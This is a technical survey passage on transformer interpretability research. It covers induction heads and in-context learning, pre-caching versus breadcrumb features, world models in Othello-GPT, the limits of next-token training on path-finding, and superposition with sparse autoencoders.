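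In V-composition, two heads move information one after the other, so together they behave like one additional head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Q- and K-composition have a larger effect on what a model can compute, because they let the later head's attention depend on more than the two tokens it compares.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, V-composition contributed little, and the main structure was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. They later found a bug in the code behind their composition diagram. The corrected diagram still showed this structure, but two of the induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is slightly more complicated than the simplest account of it.

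### An induction head, step by step

Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter is any token, and suppose the model has to predict what comes next.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at B now contains two pieces of information: the current token is B, and the previous token was A. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the previous-token marks. The scores below are invented, but they show the match:

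| Position | Current token | Previous-token mark | Score for query A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 |

After the softmax, position 2 receives over 99 per cent of the attention. The OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of B. When there is no match, an induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

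The algebra shows where the second layer comes in. Write eⱼ for the embedding of the token at position j, and use superscripts for the layers. If the first head attends entirely to the previous position, the stream at j becomes eⱼ + W_O¹W_V¹eⱼ₋₁. Considering only the current token on the query side, the second head's score is

sᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀ(W_Q²ᵀW_K²)eⱼ + eᵢᵀ(W_Q²ᵀW_K²)(W_O¹W_V¹)eⱼ₋₁

The second term compares the current token with the token before position j. A standard one-layer model has only the first term. Its head could attend to the earlier A, but it would then copy A. It could also attend to B because B often follows A in the training data, but it cannot use the fact that B followed A in this particular text.

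The same rule works for any two tokens A and B, provided the model has usable embeddings for them, even if it has never seen them together. A table of pair frequencies from the training data could not predict such a pair. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current token, although the sequence had none of the regularities of ordinary text.

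The researchers also checked the weights. If the account is right, the matrix in the second term should give high scores when two tokens are the same, and the OV circuit should make a token raise its own logit. They tested for both using eigenvalues, which should be mostly positive for a matrix that maps tokens back towards themselves. The induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but strong K-composition can come with positive or negative eigenvalues, so the heads could have failed the test.

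### The evidence on in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of information in the prompt to improve its predictions, without changing its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the earlier copy of the token that should come next and raised that token's logit.

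The study covered 34 models. Some were small, with one to six layers, and were trained both with and without MLP layers. Others ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly, typically after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4. A value of 0.4 nats means that the geometric average probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, while one-layer models showed neither induction heads nor the abrupt rise in in-context learning.

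Individual predictions changed as expected if the models were copying earlier text. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

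kⱼ′ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a learned number and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change does the previous-token head's job, so a single layer can support induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLP layers, removing induction heads from the trained network eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

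| Claim about induction heads | Small, no MLP layers | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" evidence rating looks generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. They also pointed out that the abrupt change might be when layers learn to compose in general, in which case other mechanisms could have formed alongside induction heads. The 0.4-nat difference stayed roughly constant for the rest of training, while the loss at token 50 kept falling. Later gains therefore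 started from a better baseline and may have needed different mechanisms.

Olsson and colleagues had another reason to think that induction heads mattered in large models. Some heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test did more than copy text literally. One attended from a word in a French or German sentence to the corresponding place in an earlier English version. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, and often skipped lines that shared a word but had the wrong pattern. These examples were selected, so they show that such heads exist but not how much they contribute to the model's in-context learning.

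### Copying and reasoning

Induction heads show that a model can predict the next token by applying a procedure to its context, even when its training data contain no statistics about the pair of tokens involved. An earlier layer produces the procedure's intermediate result, the previous-token mark, which works for any pair of tokens.

But the mark only records word order, which is already in the prompt. Literal copying can't produce "Texas" or "Austin" on the Dallas prompt, because the model has to supply both from what it learned in training.

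Repeated copying can come somewhat closer to inference. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to follow chains of letter pairs. For example, if a prompt contains "C2", "DC" and "GD" and ends with "AG", the G in "AG" leads to "GD", the D leads to "DC", and the C leads to the answer, "C2". The model followed up to four links by retrieving one pair after another. Each retrieval depended on the previous one, as steps of reasoning do, but every link was in the prompt and the model had been trained specifically on this task.

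Olsson and colleagues also could not reverse-engineer the more abstract heads in their 2022 work. A head that matches "April fish" with "January bird" must respond to something other than the tokens, presumably the categories of month and animal. Researchers did not begin to identify the features involved in this matching directly until 2025.

### How later work has revised the role of induction heads

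Later experiments confirmed the basic mechanism in small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe the weights of a simplified model, and the three that make up an induction head drive the fall in loss. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can also blend evidence from longer and shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did.

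The larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, has held up less well, largely because researchers define the term differently. Many use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model applies it to a new case. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. Induction heads generally mattered more on the 2022 loss measure, so the difference in measures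 explains much of the apparent contradiction.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and suggested that learning to copy might help a model learn the more abstract skill. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how far that skill depends on copying. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model without the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict, which removed 31.7 per cent of the training signal. Only one of its 128 heads became a strong induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the abrupt change disappeared.

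The model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as giving "Cairo" for "Egypt" after examples of other countries and their capitals. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model scored 15.1 per cent. These accuracies are low and the main comparison used one training run per condition, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning depends on the sudden formation of induction heads.

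Induction heads still matter for retrieving material from the context. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing induction heads impaired recall of items in order more than removing random heads did. Other components also contribute. In the smallest of the eight open models in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

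## Features that the next token does not need, 2022 to 2026

Pretraining rewards only the prediction of the next token, yet the vector at a position can contain information that this prediction does not require. One example is the previous-token mark that feeds an induction head, which may do nothing for the prediction at its own position and matter only if an earlier word recurs. Since 2022 researchers have found larger examples, including whole game boards and words several tokens ahead. Whether these amount to preparation for later steps depends on how training produced them, which experiments from 2024 and 2026 tested directly.

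### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on game transcripts in which each token was the name of the square where a player had put a disc. The model received neither the rules nor any description of the board.

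After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

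They then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, only a little better than on an untrained network. A two-layer probe got the error down to 1.7 per cent, compared with more than 25 per cent on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by adjusting its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, and that were therefore absent from training, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

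*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes the same board more simply. Othello-GPT represents each disc as the mover's own or the opponent's, and these labels swap every turn. A black disc is "own" on odd-numbered moves and "opponent's" on even-numbered ones, so its colour depends on both the label and whether the move is odd or even, a combination that no weighted sum can compute. Linear probes for black and white therefore failed, while linear probes for own, opponent's and empty reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. Adding the matching direction to the residual stream was enough to edit the board, leaving 0.10 errors after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one.

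The board is an intermediate concept, since it appears in neither the list of moves nor the next move. From about the middle of the game, however, Othello-GPT sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may suffice late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler method.

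Most of the board is useful for predicting the next token, because legal moves depend on it. The puzzling squares are those that make no difference. Suppose a short row reads "empty, opponent's, own, own". The mover can play on the empty square and trap the opponent's disc. If that disc changed colour, the move would be illegal. If only one of the other two discs changed colour, the move would stay legal, so a model could ignore the colour of one of them at this turn without making its prediction worse.

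### Later tokens in a single vector

Language models also carry information about tokens beyond the next one. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of it they could recover from the residual stream at one position in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers took the vector at "in" from one layer, used it to replace the last vector in an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and checked whether the model then produced "New", "York" and "City".

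The most accurate version replaced the words of the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained for the task. It matched GPT-J's own output for the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a table of which token usually follows which. Its accuracy on that token ranged from 26 per cent where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was low to 95 per cent where it was highest. This accuracy peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy on the immediate next token peaked in the last layer.

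These figures somewhat overstate how much a single vector encodes about later tokens. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The run that received the vector also contained the tokens generated in between, so "New" was already in the context when the model had to produce "York". A later token can also be readable from the vector without the model having planned it. For example, a representation of New York City makes "New", "York" and "City" likely in turn, without any separate preparation for the last two.

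### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named the two explanations. Under pre-caching, a model computes something at one position because later positions will use it, even if it does not help the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones that later positions need.

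Pre-caching is possible because later losses affect the weights at earlier positions. All positions use the same weights, but one can imagine a separate copy at each. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the copy at position i, the total gradient is

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i adjust an earlier position's computation to improve a later prediction, and attention carries this signal back. Wu and colleagues deleted these terms, a procedure they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions and use what they compute, but training never adjusts that computation to help later predictions. The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching helps prediction.

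They first built a task that needs pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip zₙ, which equals 1 with probability p. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but it is much easier if each position computes its own sine in the first layer, even though it doesn't need it yet, and a later position adds up ten of them in the second. Two-layer transformers learned to do this. With p = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. With p = 0.01, any given sine has about a 90 per cent chance of never being used, yet the ordinary model still computed it and reached a loss of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model.

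Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieved all but 0.12 nats of that reduction. Most of what small GPT-2 gains from its context therefore comes from breadcrumbs, features computed to predict the next token that also help predict later ones. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary model near the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but fell behind as the text went on.

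Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia family of open models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion. These models had already had ordinary pretraining before the researchers continued training them with or without the extra terms, so the comparison does not show how a large model would perform if trained myopically from the start. Arithmetic also depended on pre-caching at a smaller scale. A GPT-2 trained to multiply correctly answered 96 per cent of seven-digit by four-digit problems with ordinary training and 60 per cent with myopic training.

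### Three parts of one gradient

Comparing whole models through myopic training cannot show where a particular feature came from. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) introduces a way to trace single features back to parts of the training signal. A feature counts as useless for next-token prediction, in the paper's sense, if some optimal predictor could do without it.

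Fix a position i and a layer k, and call the residual-stream vector there r. Write Lⱼ for the loss on the prediction made at position j. Write Lⱼˢᵍ for the same loss with a stop-gradient at r, which means that the forward pass runs as usual but the backward pass treats r as a constant, so that no training signal flows through it. The gradient then splits into three parts:

- The direct part is ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢˢᵍ. It is the signal that reaches the weights through r from the prediction at position i itself.
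- The pre-cached part is Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼˢᵍ). It is the signal that reaches the weights through r from predictions at other positions. Only later positions contribute, because earlier ones cannot attend to i.
- The shared part is Σⱼ ∇Lⱼˢᵍ. It is all the signal that does not pass through r.

The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up to the full gradient ∇L, because every stop-gradient term is added once and subtracted once. For example, suppose a text has three predictions, r is at position 2, and the three losses have slopes of 1, 5 and 4 for one weight, or 1, 3 and 3 with the stop-gradient. The direct part is 5 − 3 = 2, the pre-cached part is (1 − 1) + (4 − 3) = 1, and the shared part is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. They add up to 10, the same as 1 + 5 + 4.

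Circuit sharing, as Rofin and colleagues call it, is the new element in this account. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so when training builds a feature at positions that need it, those weights tend to compute it at positions that don't.

They tested the idea on two toy tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, a sequence begins with ten random tokens, followed by ten drawn from whichever tokens were most frequent in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, the second half is drawn from the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. Because the first half is random, neither "most frequent token so far" nor "the previous token is A" helps predict the next token there.

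The researchers removed pre-caching with myopic training, and removed circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. In both tasks, probes recovered the useless feature least reliably when both sources were missing, and restoring either one helped. Accuracy on the first token of the second half shows what each task requires:

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
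|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic with separate weights | 0.96 | 0.76 |

A single attention layer can solve Majority by counting, but Conditioned Majority needs two layers that compose much as they do in an induction head. Without pre-caching, training does not encourage the first layer to write the previous-token marks.

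### Why the Othello board is fragile

The success of Othello-GPT led to harder tests, and some models failed them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa and colleagues, requires a model to allow the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same position, and different continuations after sequences that lead to different positions. The Othello model trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games did not, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced it off its preferred line of play. A model trained on random walks through a map scored 100 per cent on the first requirement when the test covered only the next token, and 50 per cent when it covered longer continuations.

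A later study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained an Othello model further to output the full board. The model's boards were often wrong but still accurate enough to give the correct legal moves. It tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) is more favourable to world models. It reports up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the representations of seven language models to the game without labelled examples, but it does not remove this weakness.

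The three-part gradient predicts this kind of weakness, because boards with the same legal moves differ only in squares irrelevant to the next token, and those squares should get no direct signal. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer Othello model on random games and called a disc useful on a given turn if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

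They then measured where each representation had come from. They used the finished model's probes as the feature directions and repeated the whole training run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form. A positive total means that this part of the gradient helped to build the feature. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were:

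| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct interval includes zero, while the pre-cached and shared intervals are entirely positive. The model therefore still learns these squares, but from less total signal. The shared part contributes most, with the middle of its interval at about 6.4, compared with 1.8 for the pre-cached part. This means the model represents an irrelevant square mainly because the same weights have to represent that square when it matters, and to a lesser extent because the information is useful for later moves.

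This is good evidence about the source of the gap, though it comes from one training run and 16 central squares, and the results varied considerably between stages of the game. The definition of "useless" is also based on flipping one disc at a time. In the row "empty, opponent's, own, own", both of the mover's discs count as useless, although flipping both would make the move illegal. Some squares in the "useless" column therefore matter in combination, which probably makes the measured gap too small. The account also doesn't explain why the championship model did so much worse than the one trained on random games. The championship model had only about 112,000 training games, compared with 20 million, and expert players avoid most of the positions that a test can reach.

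A smaller check also found features that the next token does not need. In 2026 a researcher writing on an online forum proposed that a feature is present in the residual stream if and only if the next token requires it, and published predictions before training small transformers on two new kinds of data. Both predictions failed. In a maze task, the researcher predicted that the starting cell would be absent at later steps, but a probe recovered it with accuracy 0.152 higher than on an untrained network, above the agreed threshold of 0.10. In web-server logs, the researcher predicted that a running count of large responses would be absent, but the probe's advantage was 0.22 even after a correction for position. These results count against the strict rule, but the models were tiny, and the researcher did not measure gradients, so the results do not show whether pre-caching or sharing was responsible.

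### What language models prepare in advance

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Myopic models reached a loss of 3.29 and ordinary ones 2.53. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, a much larger model. The two experiments differed in text, architecture and amount of training, so model size is not the only thing that determines how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

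Pre-caching contributed little to grammatical features. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones, and the direct part of the gradient accounted for most of these features. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks a token's position in the original story, which the models had to estimate from the content because they saw only 64-token excerpts. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached part contributed more to this feature than the direct part did.

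Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, the researchers used an approximation. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If d is this change at a given position, the score is

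Q = (sum of d over later predictions) / (d for the immediate next token)

A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.1 and later ones by 0.4 in total has Q = 4. Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. A feature for class and method definitions in programs, which plausibly matters for many later lines, had the highest Q, and a feature for the article "An" had one of the lowest. Strengthening high-Q features made the model write more code and punctuation.

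Rofin and colleagues also used Gemma to test whether pre-caching explains the decoding of later tokens. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next and checked which features the maps relied on. The maps relied less on features with high Q, which suggests that breadcrumbs explain most look-ahead of this kind. The result covers only averages over ordinary text and information that a linear map can extract, so pre-caching may still occur in particular cases, such as when a model selects a rhyme word before writing the line.

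### A path that next-token training does not find

Circuit sharing and pre-caching can supply features that the next token does not need, but they sometimes fail to supply a feature that it does need. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task to show this, using a star-shaped graph with several separate arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

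Suppose the links are 7→3, 3→9, 7→2 and 2→5, and the goal is 5. The correct path is 7, 2, 5. Choosing 2 over 3 at the first step requires look-ahead, but this is easy to do by starting at the goal and following the links back to the centre, 7.

Training gives the model a shortcut because the input contains the correct nodes before the one being predicted, a practice called teacher-forcing. Once the input contains 2, the model only has to find the link that starts with 2 and copy its other end, which takes something like an induction head. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the first. The model therefore has to learn the whole backward search from a single token, with no signal for partial success, because one wrong step in the search generally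 produces a wrong first node. If there are five candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 3,125 combinations works.

The models failed as this argument predicts. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs each. All three fitted the training data perfectly, but their accuracy on new graphs of the same shape was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms. This is the accuracy expected from guessing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed the arm containing that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

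The gradient account suggests why pre-caching does not help here. Once the cheat gives the later nodes probabilities close to 1, their losses produce almost no gradient, which could otherwise in principle train the model to work out the path in advance. Othello has no comparable shortcut, because predicting legal moves from the list of earlier ones requires some computation of the board. The later losses therefore continue to train that computation.

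Even small transformers trained from scratch learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, so the architecture is not the obstacle. Replacing the correct nodes in the input with dummy tokens, which removes the cheat, also worked on some of the easier graphs. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that transformers trained to predict two tokens at a time learned to reason backwards from the goal. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that on graphs with five arms and paths of length five, models trained to predict up to four extra tokens still failed, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved every test case.

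This failure limits what one kind of training finds within a single forward pass, and it does not apply to every model that emits one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a chain of thought before the answer can make such problems learnable, since the model could write out the backward search first. Even without a chain of thought, next-token training does not always produce models that represent only the next few tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on artificial grammars with models trained on other path-finding tasks. In the grammar models, the activations before the first output token carried information mostly about the next few tokens. In models trained on the longer path-finding task, those activations carried a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead, whether the model was trained to predict one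 token at a time or several.

Training a model to look further ahead can also worsen its next-token prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three methods that add predictions of later tokens to the training objective all made next-token prediction significantly worse. *LightMTP* (2026) compares methods by dividing the loss in next-token quality by the gain in predicting later tokens. For the same gain, some methods lost over a hundred times more next-token quality than others, but at the scale tested, pushing any of them far enough eventually harmed next-token prediction.

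## Sparse features and the return to single neurons, 2022 to 2026

Whether two features interact depends partly on what a researcher counts as a feature. Rofin and colleagues took their Gemma features from a sparse autoencoder. Much of the research on language models from 2023 onward also used sparse autoencoders, because single MLP neurons had seemed uninterpretable. In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons and found them far more interpretable than expected.

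### Why neurons seemed unreadable

The architecture gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. An MLP's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden activations, which mixes each neuron with others, would change what the function computes. Researchers therefore call the neurons a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such step, so rotating it and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the predictions unchanged. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) explains that the argument for neurons therefore does not extend to single coordinates of the residual stream.

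Yet the neurons that researchers inspected often responded to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One neuron in an image model fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects further cases, including a 2013 study in which single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In 2020, researchers counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Nick Cammarata, who started an OpenAI project to explain neurons automatically, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that in 2023 the project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

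### Three concepts in two dimensions

The 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* offered an explanation. A network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent only 1,000 concepts. It can represent more if each concept has a direction spread over several neurons, but the concepts then interfere with one another to some degree.

Two units can store three concepts, such as "Texas", "percent sign" and "Bengali text", if each concept is assigned one of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A network can then read a concept by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

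| Active concepts | Stored vector | Dot products | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Percent sign | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Texas and percent sign | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept comes through perfectly when it is the only one present. When two are present, each comes through at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. If each concept is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 0.03 per cent of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is present half the time.

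The first unit is non-zero for all three concepts, so anyone examining it alone would see it respond to Texas, percentages and Bengali. If real neurons are like this, researchers have to recover the concepts as directions, without knowing in advance what the concepts are or which directions represent them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions by learning to rebuild activations from a few parts. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

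f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The list is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and b and c are learned offsets. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the copy is from the original. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, scaled by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Training also fixes the length of each decoder column at 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the columns.

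In the plane above, a dictionary of the three concept directions rebuilds "percent sign" with a single feature at strength 1. A dictionary with directions along the two axes can also rebuild it exactly, but needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the concept directions, although nobody has told the network about the concepts. The penalty also makes the rebuilt vector slightly too short. With λ = 0.1, the loss for a lone concept is (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is smallest at f = 0.95, so the vector is 5 per cent too short. A later version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

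A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it reads the input to an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output. It minimises ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² plus a sparsity term. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, instead of breaking down a vector at one place in the model as an autoencoder does. Its encoder weights determine which earlier features can switch a feature on, and its decoder weights determine what that feature adds to the residual stream. Attribution graphs use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers.

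### From a toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and recovered features that seemed to have single meanings, including one for "God". Its researchers worried that the method would not work on large models. Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) reported millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized production model.

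One of the features became active both when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge and when it was shown a picture of the bridge, so it tracked something more abstract than the words. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a public demonstration in which the company turned this feature up and left the altered model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend 10 dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The researchers could also turn features related to dangerous code, crime and deception up or down.

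The demonstration showed that a direction found without labels could drive behaviour in a recognisable way. Like other strong steering, though, it is weak evidence of what the feature does when the context sets its strength, or of which other features it normally interacts with.

### What went wrong with the dictionaries

If autoencoders discover the features a model uses, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one run to a partner in another, and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. On a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of 32,768 features were shared.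 On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other.

The extent of the problem depends on the method. Autoencoders with the standard penalty agreed more across runs than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found over 90 per cent agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features, which recur across runs, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while removing an unstable one has little effect. In a synthetic example, different runs found the same low-dimensional space but split it into different features. A structure like the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 could plausibly cause this, because any set of directions spanning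 the circle's plane would describe it about equally well.

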